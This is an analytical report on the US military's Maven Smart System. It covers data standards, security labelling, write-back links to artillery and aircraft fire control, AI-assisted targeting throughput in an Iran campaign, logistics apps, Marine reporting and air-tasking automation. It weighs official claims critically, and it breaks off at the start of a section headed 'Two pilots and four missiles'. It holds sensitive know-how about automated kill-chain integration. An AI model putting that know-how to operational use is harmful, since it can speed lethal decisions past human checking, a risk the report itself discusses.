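JC3IEDM shows how large a standard can become. It includes plans and orders, security classifications, candidate target lists and rules of engagement, according to a presentation by Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute. An agreed standard doesn't guarantee a working connection, though. The US Army's III Armored Corps wanted to receive allied sensor data through ASCA and through the programme behind JC3IEDM, but had not managed either by the time of a major 2025 exercise. *More Data-Driven Innovation*, by corps officers Bradley, Peterson and Vertrees, calls the effort "aspirational but achievable".

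Short message formats also strip out background for both aircraft and gun crews. A Link 16 track has room for little more than an object's position and identity. If a language model writes a message in a rigid format, one wrong character can make it unreadable, so it is safer to have ordinary software fill in the message from stored fields. Even then, a format check catches a missing digit in a coordinate but not two swapped digits.

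Standards can also link systems that lack a direct connection. Badder's *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven* (2025) reports that an Army aviation unit found during a 2024 exercise that its flight-planning software could not communicate with MSS. Staff were retyping flight routes onto the common operating picture. They first solved this by publishing the routes in the airspace control order, which MSS could already read. A sergeant in Iraq then led work on importing the files directly. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* dates the direct connection to June 2025, but Badder's article from that month describes it as still in development.

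### Security labels and classified networks

Military staff label individual paragraphs and fields to show who may see them, whereas companies usually control access to whole files. The howitzer's position might be releasable to every NATO member while the intercepted call that revealed it is restricted to Americans. The platform has to show an ally the position and hide the call, even though both belong to the same object. Probasco found that MSS restricts data by role and clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise with the XVIII Airborne Corps.

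A language model makes labelling harder because it blends its sources. If it summarises ten reports and one of them is top secret, the safe choice is to label the whole summary top secret, but then many of the people who need it can't read it. A better design would generate a separate summary for each audience, using only the reports that audience is allowed to see.

Classified networks are also physically separate from unclassified ones. Moving data up from an unclassified network to a secret one is easier than moving it down, because a one-way device can let data in and nothing out. Moving data down requires a guard, a system that checks every message against rules, sometimes with a human reviewer. A guard can easily check that a field contains only a grid reference, but it can't reliably judge whether a paragraph hints at how the intelligence service got its information. So a language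 model's summaries, often its most useful product, are among the hardest things to move down.

MSS has a function called Machine-Assisted Disclosure for sharing with other countries. CSIS reports that it tracks the rules on foreign release, handles requests, automatically sends releasable products to partners, and includes a policy library that uses a language model. Foreign disclosure is notoriously slow, so the function could save a lot of time, but it could also repeat one misreading of a rule across many documents before anyone notices.

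### The link to AFATDS

AFATDS, an artillery system, is the best public example of write-back because the connection is well established and the consequences are physical. It entered service in 1995, according to Breaking Defense (2025). It replaced the charts and protractors that soldiers used to calculate how to aim their guns.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a two-way link between MSS and AFATDS. MSS sends approved fire orders to AFATDS and reads information about artillery units from it. The ranking of options depends on that information. If a battery used its last suitable shells ten minutes ago and AFATDS does not yet show this, MSS may still rank that battery first.

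The "target workbench" in MSS can either pass targets to AFATDS or publish them as J-series tracks through JREAP, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. A message to AFATDS starts an artillery mission, whereas a track shows everyone on the network that something is there, and they decide how to respond.

In a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, an algorithm spotted an inflatable tank in commercial satellite imagery, and the system sent the target to a Marine missile unit, which struck it. Sending the target digitally took 743 minutes. By 2024 the corps could do it in under one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Some of that improvement presumably came from practice and simpler procedures as well as software.

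Sandboxx reports that by 2023 MSS was using AFATDS to generate fire missions in Qatar during real operations. The Kentucky National Guard, whose 138th Field Artillery Brigade served in the same operations, describes soldiers using MSS every day to find enemy systems. This supports the claim that the brigade relied on MSS, but it doesn't show that the brigade used MSS to fire at those systems.

A direct connection to AFATDS can also be unreliable. The Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System (JADOCS), an older targeting system, connects directly to AFATDS, but the volume of data "routinely overwhelms and crashes JADOCS servers", Bradley and colleagues report. They helped build a rival to part of JADOCS, so they are not neutral, but other users could easily confirm or deny the crashes. They also note that AFATDS lacks lasting data storage, so an investigator may struggle to reconstruct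 a mission if the connected platform does not keep a copy of what it sent and received.

Write-back can go beyond artillery. A Palantir representative told the defence publication Janes about a case in which the company's platform sent a Link 16 message to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile, according to Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. If the company's account is accurate, the pilot did not have to enter the target and so had one fewer chance to notice a mistake.

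### One platform or interchangeable services

MSS puts data, maps, workflows and model tools on one platform. Another approach is to build separate programs that share data through agreed interfaces, so that an army can replace one without disturbing the rest. Engineers call very small programs of this kind microservices. One might only calculate which aircraft have enough fuel to reach a given place.

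Connecting many systems through a shared centre takes fewer links than connecting each one directly to every other. For ten systems, engineers would have to build and maintain 45 direct links, but only ten if every system connected to one central data model. A single platform provides that centre ready-made, along with one set of permissions and one set of rules for each action.

Ryan Samuelson, the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, said his staff built about 33 applications in MSS in the first two weeks of the war with Iran (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). He said little else on the market combined an ontology with a place to build applications, secure development and easy sharing. The number of applications doesn't show how useful they were, and only some remain in use, but a team that had to negotiate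 access to each data source separately could hardly have built them that fast. MSS is also absorbing older programs. According to the U.S. Army, it automates tasks that staff used to do in the Command Post Computing Environment.

The objection is that whoever controls the central platform gains a great deal of power over everyone connected to it. Palantir answers that its platform is open to other companies, which is partly true. Probasco found that at least 21 companies helped develop MSS for the XVIII Airborne Corps, and a separate contractor, ECS Federal, added and removed companies as needs changed. Palantir also lets outside developers build applications on its defence ontology. Even so, the central platform can't be replaced the way these companies can. The Pentagon has already had a similar problem with language models. Undersecretary Emil Michael complained that the department had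 been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using another.

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme follows the modular approach. The Army is developing the programme's artillery application, the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), to replace AFATDS. According to Kress in *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade*, AXS runs on TAK, a common base for military applications, as an app runs on an Android phone. The designers aimed to cut training from 120 hours to 40 or fewer. A soldier who already knows TAK has less to learn, which is one of the better arguments for this design.

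The tests have become more realistic. In May 2025, AXS sent its first complete mission to a rocket launcher, which performed a dry fire, meaning that nothing was launched, according to the U.S. Army's *Army’s developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread*. In February 2026, an Army howitzer fired live rounds at a target supplied by the Marine Corps, using Marine data, according to Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026). Soldier Systems Daily reports that when AXS ran on Lattice Mesh, a data network from the defence company Anduril, crews spent less time fixing digital connections than they did with AFATDS. That article reads like a supplier's account, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

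The Air Force has gone further towards small, separate services. At an experiment in Las Vegas in April 2025, four industry teams and one Air Force team each wrote software to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against a given object. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, said the approach "begins with the decision, not the platform" (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Several teams can compete on one narrow problem, and the Air Force can keep the best answer. But the teams worked for about a week in an unclassified simulation and did not have to deal with classified networks or decades-old equipment, which cause much of the difficulty.

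In a more modest example, III Armored Corps officers in a large exercise put maps of enemy artillery and air activity on simple web pages that anyone on the exercise network could open. Bradley and colleagues report that staff did not need special terminals or the training that JADOCS requires, and that intelligence, aviation and bomb-disposal teams all found uses for the artillery map. The maps still took their data from AFATDS, and they lacked sensor data from allies. Light applications like these are quick to build partly because other systems handle the difficult connections.

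Modular systems still need a shared data model. In Palantir's ontology, a howitzer is one object and each attempt to attack it is another. Anduril's *Entity* is a single object that holds all the data associated with a known thing. A developer writing a program that transfers a howitzer's record between the two has to decide where the attack history goes. If every module came with its own data model, staff would again have to reconcile conflicting data from different systems.

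Who controls the data model therefore matters more than whether the government chooses a platform or separate services. A government that owns the model's definitions and can export all its data could accept a single platform, because it could still move to another. If one supplier controls the definitions, a set of modules may be no easier to replace than MSS. The exercises so far show that modules from different companies can work together. A harder test would be to replace one company's artillery application with a rival's and leave everything else unchanged.

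## What has integration changed in intelligence and targeting?

Analysts who use MSS spend less time searching and more time checking what software has found. Nearly all the public evidence concerns speed and quantity, so it is harder to establish whether this change makes intelligence and targeting better as well as faster.

### An analyst's day

Imagery analysts used to scan video for hours in case something appeared. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026) describes how MSS now does the first scan for the US Army's V Corps, flagging vehicles and equipment for people to review. According to Defense One, Stanley said in September that commanders now also see new satellite images within minutes instead of hours, with the detections already marked.

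Reviewing detections is quicker than watching a whole video feed, but the reviewer sees mainly what the model has marked with a yellow box. The reviewer may overlook a launcher that the model missed, or something nobody asked about, such as a busy road that has suddenly emptied. A unit can measure how often this happens only by having people search some of the imagery unaided, which uses up part of the time saved.

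Analysts also have to monitor the model's accuracy. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, through which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed MSS, soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco also reports that operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. They could do this only because they still knew how to read an image themselves. That skill may fade in analysts who have never had to work without the model's boxes.

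Work with text has changed in a similar way. An analyst used to search several databases by keyword, then read the results. MSS can now sift large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). This makes the choice of question more important. If an analyst asks for signs that an enemy brigade is about to attack, the model will look for fuel deliveries and troop movements. A good analyst also asks for signs that the brigade is not preparing to attack, such as soldiers going on leave.

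An analyst who wanted to share a report with an ally used to send a request to a disclosure officer and wait. With the disclosure function in MSS, more of the human work is checking releases that software has prepared. This change has the weakest evidence of the three, because CSIS relies on Palantir's own documents for it.

Commanders also see the analysts' work earlier. The organisers of Scarlet Dragon Oasis, a 2023 exercise, wanted an analyst, a corps commander and the defence secretary to look at the same live data instead of passing around "version 16 or 17" of a slide, according to Defense One (2023). With live data, the person deciding on a strike could see civilians who had approached the target after the analyst found it, which a slide made an hour earlier could not show.

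Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out the targeting sequence as described by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. MSS mainly shortens the time needed to build the database, match targets with munitions and later assess damage, and nothing public suggests that it has sped up the lawyer's judgement.

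Accounts differ on how much of this the language model does. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use MSS with Claude to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce a new list within minutes of an attack. Joshi says that Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps coordinate the other models and modules. Both accounts could be right if Claude turns a typed request into a query and older software produces the ranking.

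### Scarlet Dragon and the 2003 targeting cell

The best-known evidence that MSS saves labour comes from Probasco, who wrote in August 2024 that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using MSS and about 20 people, had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell handled time-critical targets, which may move or disappear before they can be struck. The corps had chosen a demanding benchmark, since many people consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in US military history.

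The date of the achievement is uncertain. The corps began Scarlet Dragon in 2020 as an artillery exercise in which AI searched imagery of wide areas (MeriTalk, 2024). CSIS dates the achievement to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 CSET study places it "several years ago" and cites Probasco, who does not name the exercise. She and her colleagues conducted interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise, in June 2023. CSIS's dates may be those of her research rather than of the achievement.

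Probasco also gives no measure of performance. Matching the 2003 cell could mean striking as many targets per day, spending as little time on each one, or making as few mistakes. The headcounts may not be comparable either. She writes that the corps had roughly 20 people "in its targeting cell", whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. The older figure may include supporting staff whom the newer one leaves out, since 2,000 is closer to the staff of an entire wartime air operations centre than to that of one cell inside it.

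MSS itself needs many support staff. During Scarlet Dragon, company engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them the system and collect complaints, while other people ran the satellites, networks and databases. According to a March article from Georgia Tech (2026), AI can work throughout the targeting cycle only because "countless human personnel" keep that cycle running.

Colonel O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on MSS and has since retired, said on a podcast that the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Economist. His ratio is more modest than Probasco's but doesn't contradict it, because he was talking about planning a whole operation. For a headquarters deciding how many people it could do without, a tenth is probably a safer guide than a hundredth, although O'Callaghan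 was assessing a project he ran himself.

Scarlet Dragon moved from simulations to live fire against practice targets. In one live-fire test, described by OODA Loop, the program picked out a decommissioned tank on the Fort Liberty training range, people confirmed the choice, and a rocket launcher destroyed it. This showed that a detection could get from an image to a launcher and that soldiers knew how to send it there. But nobody was hiding the tank or jamming the network, and no civilians lived nearby. Real enemies adapt, and according to Georgia Tech, Vietnamese decoys often misled Igloo White, an American sensor network of the Vietnam War. An exercise also ends after days or weeks, so it can't show how carefully people check detections in the second month of a war.

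Army leaders hope to go well beyond the 2003 cell, with units able to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour to choose or reject a target. For a cell of 20, that allows 72 seconds of one person's time per decision, or 36 seconds each if two people have to look at each target.

### The Epic Fury figures

The war with Iran produced much larger numbers, which officials have used to promote MSS. Most began as simple counts of targets struck. The earliest, more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, comes from a fact sheet that US Central Command (CENTCOM) issued on 1 March (Defense One, 2026). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated it at a Pentagon briefing the next day.

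A second fact sheet listed more than 1,250 targets struck in the first 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, then said early on the Wednesday that US forces had struck nearly 2,000 in under 100 hours, Rudaw reported. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) put the count at about 6,000, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 6 April, the 38th day, put it at more than 13,000.

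Taken together, the counts give a rough daily pace. The figures in the last column are approximate, because CENTCOM rounded its totals.

| Time since the start | Targets struck so far | New targets per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | More than 1,250 | 250 |
| Just under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 375 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | 445 |
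| 38 days | More than 13,000 | 280 |

The credit to Maven came separately from the strike counts. CENTCOM's sheet of 6 April lists bombers, ships and missile launchers, but not MSS. In May Stanley said that the operation had "leveraged" MSS to strike 13,000 targets, and in September that Maven had helped to strike them, according to Harper. In a Military Times article from the autumn, Terrill reports a stronger claim by unnamed officials, who say they used Maven "to identify and bomb" more than 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Cooper gave a similar number, but for everything that US forces had hit. It is not clear who first attributed that count to Maven.

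The figure of about 6 million pages of text a day also comes from Terrill's unnamed officials, with no explanation of what counts as processing a page. The nearest figure from the Pentagon itself came from the spokesperson, who told Breaking Defense that use of MSS reached about 20 billion tokens on one day of the war. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. A 500-word page is roughly 670 tokens, so 6 million pages would be about 4 billion. The two figures are compatible, since a model may read the same page for many different users.

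Hardly anyone can have read those pages in full, since reading six million pages at two minutes each would take 25,000 people an eight-hour day. The spokesperson also said that classified use of MSS rose by 89 percent from one month to the next, while peak daily tokens rose by 4,425 percent, to about 45 times the earlier level. Human activity alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase in a month, so automated programs probably did much of the reading.

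### Throughput and results

All these numbers measure throughput, the amount of work a system handles in a given time. A force that hits 300 empty sheds a day has the same throughput as one that hits 300 missile launchers. Judging the targeting also requires knowing how many targets the staff identified correctly, whether they were worth hitting, and whether hitting them changed the course of the war.

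The first day is weak evidence for fast targeting. In the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, Caine called it the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning" against these targets. MSS may have helped with that planning and with coordinating more than 100 aircraft in the first wave, but staff with months or years to prepare a target list don't need to find a thousand targets in a day. On the second day, the pace fell to about a quarter of the first day's.

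The number of dynamic targets, which appeared only after aircraft were in the air, is a better figure for judging speed but has received much less attention. According to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026), 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, or about 105 a day. Staff had to find, check and assign these while crews were flying, which is the job MSS is supposed to make faster. The Pentagon has not said how many of the 4,000 MSS found, or how long each one took.

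Software may not have limited the pace of the campaign. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a book on Project Maven, says that MSS could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. An anonymous official in her book gives the same fivefold gain, so the two figures may have a single origin. US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day. Part of the gap exists because a target can be processed and then rejected. The rest suggests that the pace depended on aircraft, munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than 100,000 sorties in about six weeks without such software. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) puts the total for Epic Fury at just over 10,200 sorties.

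The same White House statement breaks the targets down by type, from more than 2,000 command-and-control sites to more than 450 ballistic missile targets. The seven categories add up to about 7,500. That leaves some 5,500 targets, or two in every five, without a general description, though the list is not meant to be complete.

Caine estimated that US forces had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defence systems and sunk more than 90 percent of its regular fleet. Defense One (2026) reported that other officials and analysts had told the Washington Post the administration might be overstating its success. They pointed to the downing of an F-15 and then of an A-10 that was helping to rescue the F-15's crew. Even if Caine's percentages are exact, they describe what the whole force achieved. Isolating the contribution of MSS would require an estimate of how the same aircraft would have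 done with the old software, and nobody has published one.

### The argument over speed

Cooper made the officials' case on 11 March, saying that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that quick retargeting also has the military advantage of keeping an enemy from rebuilding what it has lost. Stanley has also argued that the method is safer. He told a conference in May that humans and machines both make mistakes when working alone, and that a good team of the two would make fewer.

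That last claim is the most important, and the Pentagon could test it against its own records, but it has released very little. It declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the Iran war, and both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

Critics argue that people lose the ability to check targets as the process gets faster. Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality", a worry that Israel's target-generation systems had already prompted. Joshi criticises the campaign's strategy, in which he sees "operational excellence" but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the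 aims of the war. Faster software can't supply that connection, and a high daily count of targets may make its absence easier to overlook.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, finds no evidence that Maven's models reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced them in December 2017. According to the headline, harm increased. That doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the first Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia that same year and US forces were carrying out many more of them. Still, the lack of evidence for a reduction counts against any confident claim that AI has made targeting safer.

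Shabibi also recounts the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed but could not identify the people inside. The resulting attack killed two men whom a survivor described as farm workers, an account the US military rejected.

The value of speed depends on the target. A mobile launcher may drive away within minutes, before a staff can finish an hour of checks. A factory or headquarters building will still be there tomorrow, so another day of checking does little harm and may reveal that the building has changed hands. By Caine's count, roughly 9,000 of the 13,000 targets were not dynamic. The officials' argument is convincing for the other 4,000, but the critics have the better case for most of the 9,000, and the time that MSS saves on paperwork could go into checking them.

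### Other countries' systems

NATO's version of MSS is the system most similar to the American one. Palantir built it, and it serves Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. According to *Project Maven*, NATO planned to start using it within 30 days of the purchase, but full technical capability took about 15 months. Full technical capability means that the system is installed and working. NATO has not published figures on whether its analysts find more or make fewer mistakes than before.

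In September 2025 the British government also announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military decision-making and targeting, with "opportunities" worth up to £750 million over five years, though this is not a firm order. The British Army has its own targeting network, Asgard, which links sensors, software and weapons from several suppliers. Soldiers tried it out in Estonia in 2025. The government wants a wider "digital targeting web" to connect all the services by 2027. As with Scarlet Dragon, the results so far come from exercises and are reported mainly by the people running them.

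Volunteers from a drone group called Aerorozvidka started Ukraine's Delta system, and the defence ministry later took it over. Delta puts drone video, satellite images and reports from troops on one online map, which soldiers can open on ordinary laptops and tablets. Ukraine has used it for years against an enemy that jams, hides and shoots back, which is a harder test than any exercise and a much longer one than the 38 days over Iran. But most claims about its performance come from Ukrainian officials, and there is no clean comparison between fighting with Delta and fighting without it because both sides change their methods every few months.

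China is the hardest case to assess. Its armed forces have a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which software combines data from many sensors to find weak points in an enemy's network for forces to strike. The concept resembles what MSS does, but it doesn't show that China has fielded such a system, and there is little reliable public information about which Chinese headquarters use such software or how well it works. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its commanders have no combat results of their own to learn from.

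## What has integration changed in logistics, air planning and reporting?

Outside targeting, MSS now gathers and summarises some routine information, which officials say saves hours of staff work. Air planning has changed much less, and most research on it describes software that nobody has built yet.

### Transportation Command in the Iran war

US Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops and cargo around the world for the other commands and takes sick and injured troops to hospital. Its commander, General Randall Reed, and its operations directorate pushed for it to adopt MSS, and it had begun using the system by 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025).

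When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command moved data scientists and engineers from its analysis centre onto the floor of its global operations centre. Until then they had worked in a different building, where a problem might reach them by email. On the floor they could see the operators' screens, which showed force movements and Iranian counterattacks. When operators brought them a problem, they had 24 hours to produce a first working version of an app, which they then revised as users commented. Samuelson, the command's data and AI chief, told Vincent that they made the 33 or so apps of the first two weeks this way.

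One of these tools picked out the State Department cables likely to affect Transcom and summarised them. Transcom's political adviser was receiving hundreds of pages of cables, and a few mattered a great deal because they dealt with access to bases and airspace. Spain, for example, refused the use of its bases at Rota and Morón and then closed its airspace to US flights connected with the war. Aircraft coming from Britain might have to fly farther west over the Atlantic or cross France instead, according to AVweb's *Spain Bars U.S. Iran-Related Military Flights From Its Airspace*. Missing a relevant cable is much worse than including an irrelevant one. The adviser can skip an unneeded summary in seconds, but a missed cable about Spain could leave a tanker crew with a flight plan they can't use.

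Another tool collected the data in MSS on aircraft movements and cargo over 24 hours, and each morning Reed could ask for a summary of what had happened. He got the answer, including how many movements were late, in about 15 seconds. Samuelson said the same work used to take four or five people hours. If each person spent three hours on it, the tool would save 12 to 15 hours of staff time a day.

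But the 15 seconds cover only the wait for the answer, not the work of keeping the data feeds running or any time spent checking the result. The old team also had to decide what counted as late, and somebody now has to write that decision into the software. For example, an aircraft that leaves six hours behind its original schedule may be on time by the revised one.

Other tools predicted demand from munitions consumption data and filled gaps in fuel and maintenance records, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which summarises the same interview. Central Command's leaders now see Transcom's data on their own commander's dashboard through shared links instead of slides or emails. Samuelson said that about half of the early tools, so 16 or 17 of these prototypes made in a day, were still in use eight months later.

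All these figures come from Samuelson, who has an interest in the programme's success. The Vanguard USA found no second source for the number of apps, and nobody has independently checked the time savings. There is no public figure for how often the summaries were wrong.

Reed worries about deliberate deception as well as ordinary mistakes. He warned in September that enemies could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (Lawrence, 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*). He also wants to replace predictable supply routes with randomised ones. Software that always picks the fastest route would undermine this, because an enemy with a map and similar software could predict the route.

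### The Marines' situation reports

Marine units used to write their situation reports as documents, which headquarters compiled and shared by hand. On 7 July 2026, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus* (2026) made ODIN, an app inside MSS, the official tool for these reports. Units must also use it to report "operations, activities, and investments", a Pentagon category that includes exercises and work with allies.

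Marines enter structured data in ODIN instead of writing a narrative, according to Terrill (2026), in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*. The system's AI tools combine the entries on a continuously updated dashboard for commanders. The data also go into shared databases that other units can use, in a form that meets the Joint Staff's requirements. Before the change, commanders had to activate their own MSS licences and make sure key staff did the same.

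It isn't clear how much of this needs AI. Once every battalion enters its number of working vehicles in the same field, ordinary software can add them up. A language model would have been more useful for the old reports, in which one unit might write "two trucks down" and another "vehicle readiness 90 percent". The dashboard's figures can also be out of date. If a company reports only once a day, its figures may be almost 24 hours old while others on the screen change every few minutes.

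A form can lose information that a narrative would keep. A captain writing freely might mention that the Marines had hardly slept for three days, or that local people had stopped coming to the market, neither of which fits in a numerical field. To keep these remarks, the app would need space for comments, and somebody at headquarters would have to read them.

Lieutenant General Jay Bargeron, who authorised the change, says ODIN will reduce administrative work. Comparing the hours staff spent on reports before and after July would test this. His service, the U.S. Marine Corps (2026), also calls ODIN the "authoritative" platform for operational reporting. Staff therefore know which record is official, but if the dashboard shows 12 working vehicles and a sergeant on the radio says nine, they still have to find out which number is right.

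It is unclear whether ODIN also replaces the manual process for after-action reviews. Terrill writes that it does, but the order's statement of purpose moves only situation reports to the new platform and repeats the existing requirements for after-action reports. It is also unclear how all units could comply. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates use of new digital app for SITREPs* (2026) confirms that all units had to use the app from July, but Terrill writes that until 1 October the Marines' licence covered only certain commands, and only on the secret network. Units without access presumably reported through a headquarters that had it.

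### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The 72-hour cycle that produces the air tasking order dates from the Vietnam War, and a 2024 Air Force manual still uses it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco go through the cycle to see where AI could help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of them repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks frustrated that targets that had suddenly become priorities had to wait three or four days.

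Their account is a projection. They say the system they propose does not exist, although parts of it may be in development. The table sets out what they expect at each stage. Its last column, which covers the decisions that stay with people, is partly inference.

| Stage | Hours before execution | What AI would do | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Outside the study | What the air campaign should achieve |
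| 2. Target development | 60 to 36 | Keep one current target list for every headquarters and make slides from it | Which targets matter most and which are off limits |
| 3A. Matching weapons to targets | 48 to 18, shared with 3B | Gather data on weapons, aircraft, crews and fuel | What damage to cause and how to fly the mission |
| 3B. Allocating aircraft | 48 to 18, shared with 3A | Draft the whole schedule in minutes | Whether to accept or change the schedule |
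| 4. Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | Fill in call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times | Whether to approve the orders |
| 5. Execution | The 24 hours of flying | Outside the study | How to respond to events |
| 6. Assessment | During and after the flying | Outside the study, though models could read mission reports faster | Whether the attacks worked |

The proposal for target development is the least speculative, because MSS already manages target lists for artillery and several three- and four-star headquarters brief their commanders directly from its displays. A shared list would end the confusion over conflicting copies, but it would not settle disagreements about what to hit, such as when a ground commander wants to hit bridges and an air commander wants to hit radars.

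Matching weapons to targets relies most on human judgement. Disabling a building temporarily may require a different weapon from destroying it permanently or destroying only its contents. According to the study, AI is unlikely to make these choices reliably. Squadrons usually offer a set number of flights with a standard load of weapons, and planners contact them individually when a target needs a different load. Software that shows what each squadron has could make many of those conversations unnecessary.

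The biggest gain would come in allocation, where planners assign aircraft, weapons, escorts and refuelling to every mission in the right order. Parcel companies solve a similar problem every day and reschedule as new parcels arrive. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to draft a schedule in minutes, so allocation would take a few hours with human review instead of 12 to 18. The 12-to-18-hour figure is their reading of a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, and they found the process much the same in the 2024 manual.

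This would be scheduling software, which is much older than language models. The study rejects the idea of a "massive, likely-to-hallucinate agentic LLM" that does everything.

Planning air strikes differs from scheduling parcel deliveries because aircraft may be shot at, and a strike may need escorts, jamming aircraft and tankers to arrive together. The software also needs a weight for each target that reflects its relative value. If planners give a command bunker a weight of 10 and each fuel depot a weight of 3, and aircraft are short, the software will give up three depots to keep the bunker, but not four. Some of the judgement therefore moves from drawing up the schedule to choosing the weights, which fewer people are likely to examine.

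Writing the orders is tedious and error-prone. Software already produces the rigid formats, so a language model would have the smaller job of drafting the special instructions, which are often written for people to read, and preparing versions that leave out what allies may not see.

The study doesn't estimate how long the new cycle would take. As a rough guide, cutting allocation to three hours would save nine to 15 hours, and cutting the writing of orders from six hours to one would save another five. Even if the cycle shortened by the full 14 to 20 hours, it would still take 52 to 58. Getting much below two days would also require large savings in target development. The study bases its prediction of those savings on the XVIII Airborne Corps' results with artillery, which are hard to interpret.

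Being able to change an air plan late may matter more than the total time it takes to produce one. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before execution. Adding two dozen targets after that means taking aircraft from other missions, which changes the plans for tankers, escorts and the rest of the schedule. People can rarely work through all the consequences in time, but software could work through them quickly and offer a few options.

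Aircraft waiting on alert can also be assigned urgent targets, but only a limited number, according to the study. The Iran campaign averaged about 105 dynamic targets a day, which suggests that the limit can be fairly high when a large air force is available.

Commanders could use the time saved to check plans more carefully or to demand plans sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see AI speed up the mechanical steps may also cut the time for difficult judgements, which AI has not made quicker.

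### Ammunition resupply

Because faster targeting is of little use to an artillery battery without shells, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco apply the same approach to the Army's ammunition supply. This is again a projection, and they suggest building it as an extension of MSS.

Planners first forecast what each unit will need. MSS already contains the planned targets, so software could calculate much of the forecast from them. Next, planners collect reports of what each unit has, has used and expects to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. An Army project called LOG TAK is digitizing these reports, and the study proposes feeding them into MSS. Software would then keep a draft ammunition order up to date until a commander decided to send it. Finally, the software would use a live map of roads and threats to plan the deliveries in minutes.

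An invented example shows why current data matter. A battery reports 300 shells at dawn and then fires 40 an hour. Six hours later it has 60 left, enough for 90 minutes, but the planner's spreadsheet still shows 300. If the planner notices only then and a delivery takes four hours, the battery will have no shells for two and a half hours. A live feed would have shown the problem by mid-morning.

A forecast based on planned targets will still be too low for a unit that is attacked and has to fire at unplanned targets. People also have to decide which battery goes short when there isn't enough for all, and whether a road is worth the risk to the drivers. Officers responsible for the areas along the route have to coordinate with the convoy. According to the study, UPS doesn't deliver off-road or in contested areas, and the Army is paying for separate work on that problem.

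Air (2026), a software company formerly called Govini, says its platform predicted fuel and ammunition demand for the 4th Infantry Division during a May exercise in Colorado, replacing spreadsheets and whiteboards. It also says its models cut planning cycles "from days to minutes". Both claims come from a press release about the company's own contract, and the release gives no accuracy figures for the predictions.

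Higher headquarters have a similar problem. Stanley said in September that the war with Iran had shown that the department needed a better view of its munitions stocks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

### Two pilots and four missiles

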